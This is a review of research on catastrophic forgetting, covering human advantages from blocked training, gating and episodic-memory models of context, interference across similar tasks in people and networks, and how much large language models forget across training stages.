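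Momentum can worsen the drop in performance at a task switch. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) found the clearest drops with optimizers that carry momentum from one task into the next and so overshoot at the switch. Resetting the momentum often helped. Momentum cannot be the whole explanation, because Pusch and colleagues saw the drop whether or not they reset the optimizer.

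Making the switch less abrupt also helps. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gradually raises the weight of a new task's examples from zero, which gives the old examples time to produce a corrective gradient. This substantially reduced the drop. *STABLE* (2026) uses an optimizer that pulls the network's weights back more strongly just after a switch. Networks trained with it also retained more in the long run, so at least some of the damage from the first updates would otherwise have been permanent.

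## 2022–2025: models of the human advantage from blocks

Replay can at best make blocks as good as interleaving, so it cannot explain why people in the trees and story experiments learned better from blocks. An explanation has to cover why learning a second block does not erase the first and why mixing the tasks makes them harder to learn. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers built several models that account for both. The models differ mainly in how the learner keeps track of the current task and in how much of the solution the designers supplied.

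### Perpendicular activity in the brain

Tasks with perpendicular hidden representations do not interfere in the output weights. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) looked for this separation in people who had learned the trees task. They compared brain activity with networks trained on a simplified version. Lazy networks represented both features of every stimulus in a grid, in both contexts. Rich networks compressed the feature that was irrelevant in the current context, and represented the relevant features of the two contexts on perpendicular planes.

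*Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*, a review by members of the same group, reports that the brain scans showed activity resembling the grid in early visual cortex and the perpendicular planes of the rich networks in parts of the parietal and prefrontal cortex. The review also cites recordings from monkeys that sorted pictures of animals in two ways. About 29 per cent of prefrontal neurons were active in only one of the two tasks, and 2 per cent were active in both. But the brain does not always separate information like this. In a task that combined two memory tests, neurons responded to nearly every combination of the relevant variables.

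People were scanned after blocked training, and their representations had the perpendicular arrangement that an ordinary network reaches only when its training is interleaved. The scans do not show how people reached this arrangement from blocks, and it is less clear what interleaving does to their representations.

### A context cue that switches units off

Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, proposed a mechanism for the human advantage from blocked training. Their network received images of a blurred spot and had to judge its horizontal position in one task and its vertical position in the other. Two extra inputs, the cue units, indicated the current task. Each of the 100 hidden units added up its inputs and passed on the sum if it was positive, or zero otherwise.

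After interleaved training, 20 per cent of the hidden units were active in only one task. The weights from the two cue units had opposite signs, so one cue raised a hidden unit's input and the other pushed it below zero, making the unit's output zero. A unit with zero output does not affect the answer, and gradient descent does not change its weights. Blocked training produced no such units because the network ignored the cue, as earlier networks had.

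The researchers then set the cue weights by hand, to +1 and −1 for half the hidden units and the reverse for the rest. With these weights fixed, the network learned from blocks without forgetting. To let a network find such weights for itself, they followed each gradient step with a Hebbian step, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. They used a version called Oja's rule:

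change in w = ηy(x − yw)

Here x is the list of inputs to a hidden unit, w is the list of their weights, y is the weighted sum of the inputs, and η is the learning rate. The term ηyx strengthens the weights from inputs that are active when the unit is. The term −ηy²w shrinks all the weights so that they don't grow without limit.

Averaged over many trials, the weights stop changing when:

Cw = (average of y²) × w

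C is a table of the average product of each pair of inputs. In the equation, multiplying w by C changes the length of w but not its direction. Several directions can satisfy this, and the rule converges to the one along which the inputs vary most.

If the two cue inputs are (½, −½) in task A and (−½, ½) in task B, only the difference between them varies, so their weights w settle at about (0.71, −0.71) or (−0.71, 0.71). In the first case, the cue adds 0.71 to the hidden unit's input during A and subtracts 0.71 during B. Unless the picture contributes more than 0.71, the unit stays off throughout B, and gradient descent on B cannot damage what the unit learned for A.

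With the Hebbian step, the network still performed the first task almost perfectly after a block of the second. But this result depends considerably on design choices. The cue has its own inputs, and the network learns it through Oja's rule only because it varies more than anything else in the input. When Flesch and colleagues used pictures of trees, the cue no longer varied the most, and they had to restrict the Hebbian step to the weights from the cue units. The network also forgot more when they lengthened the blocks without retuning the learning rates, although even with blocks twice as long it did better than a network without the Hebbian step.

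Another difficulty is that centring the cue around zero assumes the learner knows about task B while still learning task A. The researchers avoided this by centring the cue only when task B began.

### A cue that lags behind

Switching units off prevents forgetting but does not make interleaving any worse. For that, the model has a "sluggish" cue, which carries over part of the signal from earlier trials:

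cue used now = (1 − α) × current cue + α × cue used on the previous trial

If α is 0.9 and the tasks come in random order, the current task accounts for an average of 55 per cent of the signal and the other task for 45 per cent. When the tasks come in blocks, the current task's share passes 99 per cent after 44 trials of a block.

Such a blurred cue is a poor guide to which rule applies. As the researchers raised α, networks trained on interleaved tasks moved from two separate boundaries towards a single diagonal one. Interleaved training had encouraged the same compromise in the gardening game's players. Flesch and colleagues argue that a sluggish cue is reasonable in daily life, where people usually stay in one context, such as an office or a motorway, for some time.

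To compare the model with people, they gave networks the same 200 trials per garden that the players had, and trained 50 networks on each schedule. The table compares these networks with ordinary ones and with 95 players from the blocked and interleaved groups.

| Measure | People | Ordinary network | Network with both additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | Higher after blocks | Higher after interleaving | Higher after blocks |
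| Influence of the irrelevant feature | Larger after interleaving | Larger after blocks | Larger after interleaving |
| Error in the angle of the boundary | Larger after interleaving | Larger after blocks | Larger after interleaving |
| Random errors | No clear difference | No clear difference | More after interleaving |

The model matches people on the first three measures but not on random errors. An earlier version of the paper, by Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022), gives a Hebbian learning rate of 0.0026 for blocked training and 0.000327 for interleaved training, about eight times lower, so the two groups of networks differed in more than the order of the trials. The researchers had searched for learning rates that let the networks master the task, and then chose the sluggishness and decision noise that best reproduced people's choices. The comparison therefore shows that the mechanism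 can produce human-like errors, which is weaker evidence for the model than predicting them in advance would be.

A Hebbian step also helped networks with the task in which people combined two rules to place coloured shapes. According to the 2022 review, networks with the step generalized to new combinations much as people did. Like other methods that keep tasks strictly apart, the step reduces transfer between them.

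### Gates controlled by the prefrontal cortex

In *A Neural Network Model of Continual Learning with Cognitive Control*, Russin, Zolfaghar and colleagues (2022) derived a similar design from theories of the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain. According to these theories, this region keeps the current goal active and adjusts the rest of the brain to suit that goal.

The task involved 16 people, ranked by popularity and by competence. On each trial, a network received two faces and a cue, and had to choose the person who ranked higher on the cued quality. An ordinary network learned this perfectly from interleaved trials, but after a block of trials on one quality and then a block on the other, it had forgotten much of the first.

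The researchers then added a control layer that multiplied each hidden unit's activity by a gate between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). One cue opened half the gates and the other cue opened the other half. This was enough to prevent most of the forgetting. A further setting, λ, made the gates slow to close:

gate now = clip(control signal + clip(previous gate − 1 + λ))

The clip function limits values to between 0 and 1. If λ is 0, a gate closes as soon as its cue disappears. If λ is 0.9, an open gate takes ten trials to close, at 0.1 per trial. This hardly matters in a long block, but when the cues are mixed, both halves of the network stay largely open. With λ at 0.9, accuracy barely changed after blocked training but fell after interleaved training, so blocked training gave higher accuracy.

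Russin and colleagues also found that weakening the control signal to a tenth of its strength removed the disadvantage of interleaving. They interpret this as a trade-off, in which stronger control prevents forgetting but makes switching harder. The equation suggests a simpler reason, because a gate that opens only to 0.1 closes completely within a single trial, leaving nothing to carry over to the next task. The result may depend on this particular way of closing the gates.

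The model's designers set the gates by hand, and the control layer learned nothing. They also built in the slow closing, which this task did not require. They expect the brain has it for other reasons, such as holding information in mind while planning. They did not fit the model to human errors. The evidence that people find this task easier in blocks is a personal communication from the experimenters who designed the task, whose pilot participants had struggled with interleaved trials.

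### Episodic memory and learned contexts

Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, built a model that has to discover the context for itself, as people did in the story experiment. It combines a context layer, which changes gradually from one event to the next, with an episodic memory, which stores each experience separately. At every event in the sequence, the model goes through these steps:

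1. The context layer combines its previous state with the current event.
2. The model compares the event and its context with everything in memory. It predicts the next event by averaging what came next in the stored cases, giving more weight to the most similar ones.
3. When the next event arrives, backpropagation adjusts the context layer to reduce the error in the prediction.
4. The model adds the event, its context and the event that followed to memory as a new entry.

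New memories do not overwrite old ones, but the model can retrieve the wrong one. When a block ends, memories from the old setting produce wrong predictions, and these errors push the context layer to represent the new setting differently. The context then stays stable long enough for the model to store many memories with it. In interleaved training, the setting keeps changing, and the two contexts never separate properly.

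Giallanza and colleagues trained 58 copies of the model on the sequences from the story experiment. After blocked training, the copies predicted events almost perfectly, even when the settings were mixed in the final test. After interleaved training, they stayed close to chance. A simple classifier identified the setting from the context layer's activity 88.5 per cent of the time after blocked training and 59.5 per cent after interleaved training.

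The interleaved readers' results varied widely, but the interleaved copies' results seem to have varied less. The standard error implies that the classifier's accuracy typically varied by about 5 percentage points from copy to copy.

The same approach worked for the trees task after the researchers added a second pathway that learned to link stimuli and contexts directly to responses. The model's test accuracy was 82.2 per cent after blocked training and 79.3 per cent after interleaved training, compared with 91.8 and 87.6 per cent for people. Blocked training produced hidden representations that emphasized the relevant feature, while interleaved training produced more similar representations for the two gardens.

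Unlike the gated models, this model receives no separate task cue and learns its own contexts. But its designers gave it a memory that stores every experience without interference, and a much higher learning rate than is normal for backpropagation. At lower rates, blocked training still had the advantage, but the model could not reach human accuracy in so few trials.

Giallanza and colleagues add that some of the disadvantage of interleaving may come from switching tasks rather than from poorer learning. People respond less accurately just after a switch, even between tasks they already know well, and none of these models separates this effect from a failure to learn the rules.

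### Two kinds of learning in one network

The models so far explain why people can learn better from blocks, but people sometimes learn better from interleaving. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* attributes the two effects to two ways of learning in one network. In-weight learning changes the network's weights, while in-context learning uses examples in the current input without changing them, as when a language model reads "strawberry, red; banana, yellow; plum" and supplies the next colour.

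Russin, Pavlick and Frank based their first task on an experiment in which Noh and colleagues showed people lines of different lengths and angles. Each item had two features, each with eight possible values, and the 64 items were divided into two categories. In the rule condition, one feature determined the category. In the rotated condition, the boundary ran diagonally, so both features mattered and no simple rule was available. The network studied 16 items from each category, either one category at a time or mixed, and then classified the other 32.

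To teach a network to learn in context, the researchers first trained it on 12,000 practice tasks of the same general kind, each with its own features. They then tested it on new tasks, either with its weights frozen or with further training allowed, and compared it with a network that started from random weights.

| Learning available | Simple rule | No simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| In-weight only | Better from interleaving | Better from interleaving |
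| In-context only | Better from blocks | Poor |
| Both | Better from blocks at first | Better from interleaving |

The result in the last row depends on how many errors the network makes. When there is a simple rule and the examples come in blocks, the network solves the task in context almost immediately. It makes few errors, so its weights hardly change and it forgets little. When there is no simple rule, in-context learning fails and the errors cause large weight changes. These changes lead to catastrophic forgetting if the categories come in blocks, so interleaving works better.

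When the rule was simple, the network did worse at first with interleaved examples than with blocked ones, but it soon caught up by changing its weights. Blocks therefore helped mainly in early learning in this task.

The second task was the coloured-shapes task with animals instead of shapes. Without practice on similar tasks, the network learned the nine combinations it studied but failed on the rest in every condition. After practice, it could also place the combinations it hadn't studied, and did so better when the examples came in blocks.

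Russin, Pavlick and Frank also gave this second task to two older language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Neither had trained on tasks designed for the experiment, but both placed many of the new combinations correctly with only the nine examples in their input. Both did better when the examples came in blocks, and poorly when the researchers rotated the layout by 45 degrees so that each feature affected both coordinates.

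### Where the preference for blocks comes from

All 12,000 practice tasks had simple rules and presented their examples in blocks. Russin, Pavlick and Frank attribute the advantage from blocks to this practice, and they confirmed it by varying the practice tasks. A network that has practised only on blocks will use blocks more easily. The experiment shows that one network can have both preferences, but it does not explain why people prefer blocks.

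Their main reply is to point to the language models, since nobody arranged the training text to favour blocks. The researchers suggest that people tend to write in an order that lets readers draw conclusions from consecutive examples, and that the models learned to expect this. They call the idea speculative. It may also be circular as an explanation of human learning. People may write this way because their memory works better when related things come together, in which case the language models have picked up a human preference from human text. The researchers also think that the brain's structure probably matters, including the gating and maintenance in the prefrontal cortex that the other models rely on.

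Russin, Pavlick and Frank also argue that their account covers more than its rivals because it produces an advantage for interleaving as well as one for blocks. This is a strength, but each model has been most successful on the kind of experiment it was designed for. The models with gates do not explain cases like the experiment with lines, where each item had a single correct category throughout and there were no conflicting tasks for a context cue to keep apart. Russin, Pavlick and Frank did not simulate the trees or the stories, where the same item requires different answers in different contexts.

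### Predictions that could separate the models

Russin, Pavlick and Frank predict that people will learn the rotated version of the coloured-animal task, whose rules are hard to put into words, better from interleaving than from blocks. The original human study did not test this. The sluggish-cue model gives no obvious reason for the advantage of blocking to reverse, because a sluggish cue blurs two tasks equally whether or not their rules are easy to describe. For diagonal rules, the results of Noh and colleagues fit the in-context account, but in the trees experiment boundaries were more accurate after blocked training, as one would expect from a sluggish cue.

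**Memory after a delay.** In-context learning changes a network's weights very little. When the researchers randomly blocked a network's access to the examples in its input, it learned more slowly and made more errors, but it remembered more once the examples were gone. They note a similar pattern in people, who learn simple associations more slowly when they have many to keep in mind but retain them better. The benefit of blocks should shrink after a delay if it comes from people working out the rule in context, but should last if blocks help people store the tasks separately in long-term memory. The wedding films are evidence against a strong form of the first prediction, because viewers who had trained in blocks still did better the next day.

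Giallanza and colleagues expect interleaving to become more useful over longer periods and with tasks that do not require different answers to the same stimulus. Flesch and colleagues suggest that a sluggish cue could help people notice what two tasks have in common when they practise them close together. Both models therefore tie the advantage of blocked training to conflict between tasks, whereas in the in-context account it depends on whether the learner can find a simple rule. An experiment could test these explanations against each other by varying conflict and the simplicity of the rule independently.

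**Brain activity after interleaving.** In the model by Flesch and colleagues, 41.3 per cent of hidden units specialized in one task after blocked training. After interleaved training with a very sluggish cue, 99.4 per cent did not specialize, and the hidden representations lined up along the diagonal, where both tasks require the same response. Scans of people who learned the trees task from interleaved trials should show the same diagonal pattern, at least in those who ended up using a single boundary for both gardens.

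## 2025–2026: similar interference in people and networks

In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) gave people and simple networks the same two tasks in sequence. About half of the people who learned two similar rules later applied the second rule to the first task, as the networks did. The researchers questioned the contrast behind the models in the previous section, that networks forget what they learn in blocks while people mostly do not.

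### Plants on a dial

People learned where six imaginary plants belonged on a circular dial in summer and in winter. Every plant's winter location was the same angle from its summer location, such as 120 degrees clockwise. On each trial, a person marked a plant's summer location, saw the correct answer, and then marked its winter location. Anyone who had worked out the angle could infer the winter location without memorizing it.

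After 120 responses, six new plants replaced the old ones without announcement. The angle stayed the same for 103 people, shifted by 30 degrees for 101, and by 180 degrees for 101. Everyone then returned to the first six plants but received feedback only for summer, so their winter answers showed which angle they were using.

Holton and colleagues paired each person with a linear network that received the same sequence of trials. Each network had one input for each of the 12 plants, 50 hidden units, and four outputs for the cosine and sine of the summer and winter angles.

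They scored accuracy as 1 minus the error divided by 180 degrees, and measured transfer by the change in winter accuracy when the new plants appeared. People's accuracy fell more after the large shift than after the small one (d = 0.93) or with no shift (d = 1.33). The networks showed the same order. This is partly a result of the measure, because a learner who keeps using the old angle is wrong by 30 degrees after the small shift and by 180 after the large one. The networks' accuracy fell by 0.17 (30/180) after the small shift, as it would if they kept the old angle. People's errors after the large shift were spread widely around the dial, so many people seem to have stopped using the old angle quickly.

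Interference was measured as the estimated share of winter answers in the retest that followed the new angle instead of the old one. The networks applied the new angle to all the old plants after the small shift, but went back to the old angle after the large one. The difference in people was in the same direction but much smaller, with a share about 0.2 higher after the small shift (d = 0.53, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.31). The researchers had preregistered this prediction, and it held in both a first sample and a replication.

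This analysis leaves out 28 people who kept using the old angle throughout the second task, 21 of them after the small shift and 7 after the large one. The researchers had planned the exclusion, since people who haven't learned a new rule can't suffer interference from it. But these people would probably have used the old angle in the retest too, so including them would probably shrink the difference.

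### Why the smaller shift does more harm

The result fits the theory that forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity, and the network's outputs show why. The table uses the example of a plant at 0 degrees in summer, with a first-task angle of 120 degrees. It compares the correct outputs for this plant with those for a new plant at the same summer location.

| Task | Angle | Correct outputs | Dot product with the first task |
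|---|---|---|---|
| First task | 120° | (1, 0, −0.5, 0.87) | 2 |
| Small shift | 150° | (1, 0, −0.87, 0.5) | 1.87 |
| Large shift | 300° | (1, 0, 0.5, −0.87) | 0 |

A shift of 180 degrees reverses the sign of both winter outputs. This makes every output pattern in the new task perpendicular to every pattern in the old one.

A new plant starts with almost no hidden activity. Summer feedback moves its activity in a direction that gives the right summer location, and transfer occurs because the existing output weights turn this activity into a winter location at the old angle. After a small shift, the network can represent the new plants mostly with the old hidden directions, and it corrects the remaining 30 degrees by changing the output weights. The first six plants use the same output weights, so their winter answers now follow the new angle, even though their input weights stay fixed while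 they are absent.

After a large shift, summer and winter feedback pushed a new plant's hidden activity in opposite directions and nearly cancelled. The networks' error stayed level for a while, then fell, and the number of dimensions in their hidden representations doubled. The two tasks' hidden representations were at 90 degrees to each other after the large shift, compared with 0 degrees in the other two conditions. This right angle meant that learning the second task left the outputs for the first intact.

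*Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks* (Bindra and Panwar, 2026) gives a more general account for deep linear networks. A layer's weights change only if the input produces activity just below them and the output error reaches them from above. If both the input and the required output are new to the network, no layer receives both signals, so learning barely starts. In the paper's experiments, networks trained from small random weights produced gradients more than 10,000 times smaller for such items than for familiar ones.

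In another worked example, which has the same structure as the 30-degree shift, the input is new but part of the required output is familiar. Learning the familiar part activates an old hidden direction. The network then learns the new part by changing the output weights along that direction, which also changes its response to an old input.

### Lumpers and splitters

Of the 80 people in the analysis who had the small shift, 38 applied the new angle to the old plants and 42 went back to the old angle, a sharp division that the average does not show. Holton and colleagues called the first group "lumpers" and the second "splitters", after Charles Darwin's description of two kinds of taxonomist.

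They compared the two groups with networks in the rich and lazy regimes, which they produced by giving the first layer small and large starting weights, respectively. Chance accuracy is 0.5.

| Measure | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in winter accuracy when new plants appeared | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Winter accuracy for a plant that never had winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
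| Summer accuracy in the first task | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Share of retest answers at the new angle | Defines the group | Defines the group | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Lumpers did better wherever the rule helped. Splitters were better at remembering summer locations, which people had to memorize one by one, so their lower scores elsewhere weren't simply due to inattention. Splitters were also better at recalling whether a plant was introduced in the first or second half of the experiment (90 per cent correct, compared with 76 per cent for lumpers).

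The splitters avoided interference but were worse at applying the rule to a new plant. Holton and colleagues also tried networks with elastic weight consolidation, replay or separate modules, but none matched the splitters' results as well as the lazy networks did. The splitters therefore seem to have protected the first task mainly by memorizing individual plants.

The match is only in behaviour. The researchers did not record brain activity, and the scale of a network's starting weights has no direct biological counterpart. They also did not test whether a person who lumps in this task would lump in another. *Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans and neural networks* reports a similar match in a different task. Some people learned little, like networks with large starting weights, while others learned one context better than the other, like networks with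 small starting weights.

### Recurrent networks on the same task

In *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) trained about 3,050 recurrent networks on the trial sequences from Holton and colleagues' experiment. Half the networks had a single group of 50 hidden units, and the rest had two separate groups of 25, one for each task, with a shared output layer. They used five scales of starting weights for each design.

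The divided networks showed little interference at any scale. With large starting weights, the single networks did about as well, so dividing the network mattered mainly in the rich regime. The division also gave the networks a context cue, because each plant's input went only to the group for its task. The benefit was smaller when both groups received every input.

In the single networks with the smallest starting weights, accuracy on the first task fell most after the large shift, which had caused no interference in the original linear networks. But an earlier version of the study, *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?*, reports that the single networks' answers moved towards the new rule most after the small shift.

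The two results can both be true, because accuracy depends on the size of the errors. A network that fully adopts the new angle after a 30-degree shift loses 0.17 in accuracy, while one that gives the new angle in only one answer in five after a 180-degree shift loses 0.20. The single recurrent networks did show some interference after the large shift, so not every design is completely protected, as the linear networks were. Korte and colleagues used the task to study networks and did not present their results as a model of people.

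### Similar tasks in blocks or mixed together

Holton and colleagues' experiment shows that people can suffer substantial interference after blocked training, and that the amount depends on how similar the two tasks' rules are. Everyone learned the first task and then the second, with no interleaved group for comparison, so the experiment does not test whether blocks help or harm people, and does not contradict the advantage of blocks in the trees experiment.

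Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, studied similar tasks under interleaved training. People predicted whether a seed would grow or die. The outcome depended on the amounts of sun and water for one kind of seed, and on the seed's position on the screen for the other. In one group, the same pattern linked features to outcomes in both tasks, while in the other group, the pattern in the second task was a flipped version of the first.

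The shared pattern made learning harder, although the researchers had expected it to help. Training accuracy was 60.4 per cent with the same pattern and 66.6 per cent with different ones (27 people in each group, d = 0.80). By the final test, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

Magnetic recordings of brain activity suggest a reason. During training, the group with the shared pattern had similar brain activity for corresponding stimuli in the two tasks. By the test, corresponding stimuli instead produced dissimilar activity, as in the other group. This reversal was statistically significant in one of two analyses and fell just short of significance in the other.

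A network model reproduced the disadvantage only when the features of the two tasks partly overlapped in its input. The shared pattern made no difference when the features were perpendicular, and it sped up learning when they were identical. This shows a condition under which similarity could be harmful, but does not establish that people represent the features this way.

Holton and colleagues found that similarity helped people learn the second task. Menghi and colleagues found that it slowed learning, and they suggest that the schedule may explain the difference. The displays also differed, since participants in the Menghi study saw both sets of features on every trial and had to ignore one of them.

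In a second study, *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*, Menghi, Vigano' and colleagues varied the schedule directly. They report that a shared structure hurt performance when people learned the two tasks interleaved, but helped when they learned them in blocks. The benefit from blocks appeared only when people learned the task about sun and water before the one about position.

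Blocked training can also harm both people and networks. *Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks* used a single task in which the answer depended on two features together. People did poorly with a blocked schedule designed to hinder networks. Separating the blocks in memory can help with two conflicting tasks, but it would not have helped here because the learner had to combine the features.

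### How fair is the comparison?

When people are compared with networks, the two usually differ in more than how they learn. One other difference is prior knowledge, as in the early word-list comparison. Holton and colleagues' participants already knew about dials, angles and seasons, while the networks started with random weights and had to learn that summer and winter locations were related. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) notes that most earlier work on remedies for forgetting used fairly small models trained from scratch.

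People and networks also received different amounts of training. Each person gave 120 responses per task, while the paired network went through the same sequence 100 times and ended with almost no error. In the small-shift group, people's winter accuracy at the end of the second task was 0.87, an average error of about 23 degrees, which is not far below the 30-degree shift. The networks may therefore show more interference partly because they learned the second task more completely. Stopping network training at human accuracy would test this.

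Unlike a network without replay, people can rehearse silently. Holton and colleagues excluded people who admitted using aids such as pen and paper, but could not rule out mental rehearsal. Participants had little reason to rehearse, though, because nobody had told them a second task was coming. The session lasted about 35 minutes on average, so sleep could not have protected their memory of the first task before the second began.

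In *The influence of blocked versus interleaved training regimes and sleep*, Habibi, Senoussi and colleagues (2025) tested people immediately after training and again 24 hours later. Participants sorted insects by their legs, antennae or mandibles, depending on the task. A night's sleep did not improve accuracy after either blocked or interleaved training. But people had learned all three tasks before they slept, so the experiment did not test whether sleep between tasks protects the earlier ones.

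The same study suggests that context cues matter. In the first experiment, which had 89 people, a coloured planet indicated the task before each insect appeared. Blocked training gave higher accuracy late in training (80 per cent compared with 67), but the groups scored almost the same on the immediate test (75 and 73). In the second experiment, with 103 people, the insect came first, and meaningful labels such as "cold" and "warm" then indicated the task. This time the advantage of blocked training lasted through both tests. Habibi and colleagues changed the order and the labels together, so either change could explain the different result.

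In Holton and colleagues' experiment, no cue marked the change of task, but each task had its own plants. Each plant had a separate input to the network, so the network had the information it needed to keep the tasks apart. After the small shift, neither the network nor the lumpers used that information.

Holton and colleagues tested recall of the old angle without winter feedback, so they did not measure savings, the faster relearning of something learned before. With that feedback, a lumper might have relearned the old angle within a few trials.

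Lumpers may also have remembered the old angle and decided that it no longer applied. The new plants could look like a correction to the old rule when the shift was only 30 degrees, but a 180-degree shift is hard to mistake for one. The lumpers' errors fit a gradual revision of a single rule better than a mixture of two rules, which is consistent with both this explanation and overwriting. It would help distinguish the two explanations to give winter feedback in the retest and compare how fast people and networks recover the old angle.

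## 2022–2026: forgetting in large pretrained models

Large language models are trained in stages that resemble blocked training. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe three stages in *Beyond Static Models*. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, fine-tuning trains it on examples of good responses to instructions, and alignment adjusts its answers to match human preferences. Each stage uses very different data from the last, yet the finished model can still recall facts that appeared only in the pretraining data. Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, argues that this kind of training could not work if large models forgot as badly as small networks do.

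### Size and pretraining

In 2022, Vinay Ramasesh, Aitor Lewkowycz and Ethan Dyer found that pretrained networks forgot less than networks trained from scratch, and that forgetting fell further as the networks and their pretraining datasets grew. Enlarging the hidden layer had not reduced forgetting in the early 1990s, but those networks started from random weights. Pretraining had nearly removed interference in McRae and Hetherington's small network in 1993, but few machine learning researchers knew of that result.

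Lampinen argues that wider networks forget less partly because their gradients for different tasks are sparser, so training on one task changes fewer of the weights that another uses. The gradients are also closer to perpendicular, which reduces interference.

Interference also matters when the data is shuffled. A rare fact may appear only once in millions of examples, and training on the others can overwrite it before it appears again. Lampinen and colleagues have argued that large models learn more than small ones largely because they retain such facts for longer.

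Some common training practices probably also reduce forgetting. Developers may add an intermediate stage to make the change in data less abrupt, penalize the model for moving too far from its earlier outputs, or fine-tune only a small part of the weights.

### Counting forgotten answers

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) measured how much released models forgot at each training stage. They tested nearly 30 pairs of models, one from before a stage and one from after, on 12 public benchmarks covering about 100 subjects. The models came mainly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had up to 32 billion weights.

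Average accuracy can hide forgetting, because a model that forgets one US president and learns another keeps the same score. Harmon and colleagues therefore tracked each question separately, counting it as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before a training stage and wrongly afterwards, and as gained if the reverse happened.

Lucky guesses complicate the count for multiple-choice questions. To correct for them, the researchers estimated the share of questions that would change in each direction by chance, where k is the number of options:

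share changed by chance = (1 − accuracy before) × (1 − accuracy after)/(k − 1)

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each, and its score falls from 800 to 700 because it loses 140 correct answers and gains 40. The formula gives a correction of 0.2 × 0.3/3 = 0.02, or 20 questions, to subtract from both the losses and the gains. After the correction, the model has forgotten 12 per cent of the questions and gained 2 per cent.

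This correction is probably too small for models that answer most questions correctly. If a model scores 80 per cent and its knowledge does not change, it will guess again on much the same questions. New guesses would turn 5 per cent of its answers from right to wrong, but the formula subtracts only 1.3 per cent. The error exaggerates forgetting, so it does not weaken the study's conclusion that forgetting is limited.

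Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low if it affects fewer than 10 per cent of questions, moderate from 10 to 20 per cent, and high above that.

| Training stage | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | Low to moderate | Little |
| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, with peaks in culture and general knowledge | Moderate, mainly in mathematics |
| Reasoning training of a base model | Mostly low, but moderate for general knowledge and high for culture | Moderate to high, mainly in mathematics and logic |
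| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, small dataset | Low | Little, except in mathematics |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, large dataset | Varied | Varied |

Larger models generally forgot less. When models were trained on large reasoning datasets, no single factor explained how much they forgot, but broader training data seemed to help. The OpenThinker models, which trained on a mixture of subjects, mostly showed low to moderate forgetting, while models trained narrowly on code showed high forgetting. Averaging a model's weights from before and after the training stage, a common remedy, did not reliably reduce forgetting.

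Some of the apparent forgetting was a failure to follow instructions. A model trained on code might answer a question about a US president and then continue with a program, or put the answer inside the code. Other models replied with a number when the question asked for a letter. Harmon and colleagues used another language model to find answers in such output. They note that their measure can count knowledge as forgotten when the model still has it but no longer produces it in response to the prompt.

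This forgetting is far milder than in 1989, when a network lost nearly everything it had learned within a few passes. But moderate forgetting still means that the model now gets wrong one or two of every ten questions it used to answer correctly. Developers also chose to release these models, and they can discard training runs that do too much damage. The study shows that a model can keep most of its knowledge through successive training stages, but not that it will do so without careful training.

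### Where fine-tuning still does harm

Harmon and colleagues contrasted their results with earlier studies that had reported greater losses. Yun Luo and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on a sequence of tasks lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 10 per cent. Another study had found that models mainly lost their ability to follow instructions.

The two bodies of work differ less than their labels suggest. Harmon and colleagues class Luo's result as high forgetting, but a net fall of 10 points would barely count as moderate on their scale. However, a net fall is losses minus gains, so the number of forgotten answers in Luo's study could have been much larger.

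Luo and colleagues also found that forgetting got worse as models grew, contrary to the general trend. One possible reason is that the larger models had more knowledge to lose. Harmon and colleagues allow for this by reporting the share of questions each model answered correctly before training, which is the most it could have forgotten.

Chen-An Li and Hung-Yi Lee found that continuing to pretrain models after alignment training damaged both their capabilities and their alignment. Training on human preferences can also make models lose earlier abilities, a loss researchers call the alignment tax.

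Replay remains in use for language models. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a replay schedule on models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights. The schedule timed replay by how much the weights had changed since the last replay session instead of by the number of training steps, because the same number of steps can change a model a little or a lot. The method consistently reduced forgetting on three benchmarks.

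### Learning from the model's own answers

The training method can also affect forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce answers from elsewhere, with reinforcement learning, which has the model generate its own answers and makes the successful ones more likely. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can.

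The researchers trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning and dozens with supervised fine-tuning, varying the settings, then compared models that had learned the new task equally well. Six tests measured the language models' older abilities, including general knowledge, common sense and programming. Scores hardly changed as models trained with reinforcement learning improved at the new task, but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

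The amount of forgetting closely followed how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model. The researchers measured this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = the sum, over possible answers y, of p₀(y) × log(p₀(y)/p(y))

Here p₀(y) is the probability that the original model assigns to answer y, and p(y) is the probability after training. The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities, and large if the trained model assigns very low probability to answers that the original often gave. It can be averaged over questions from the new task, so computing it requires no data from old tasks.

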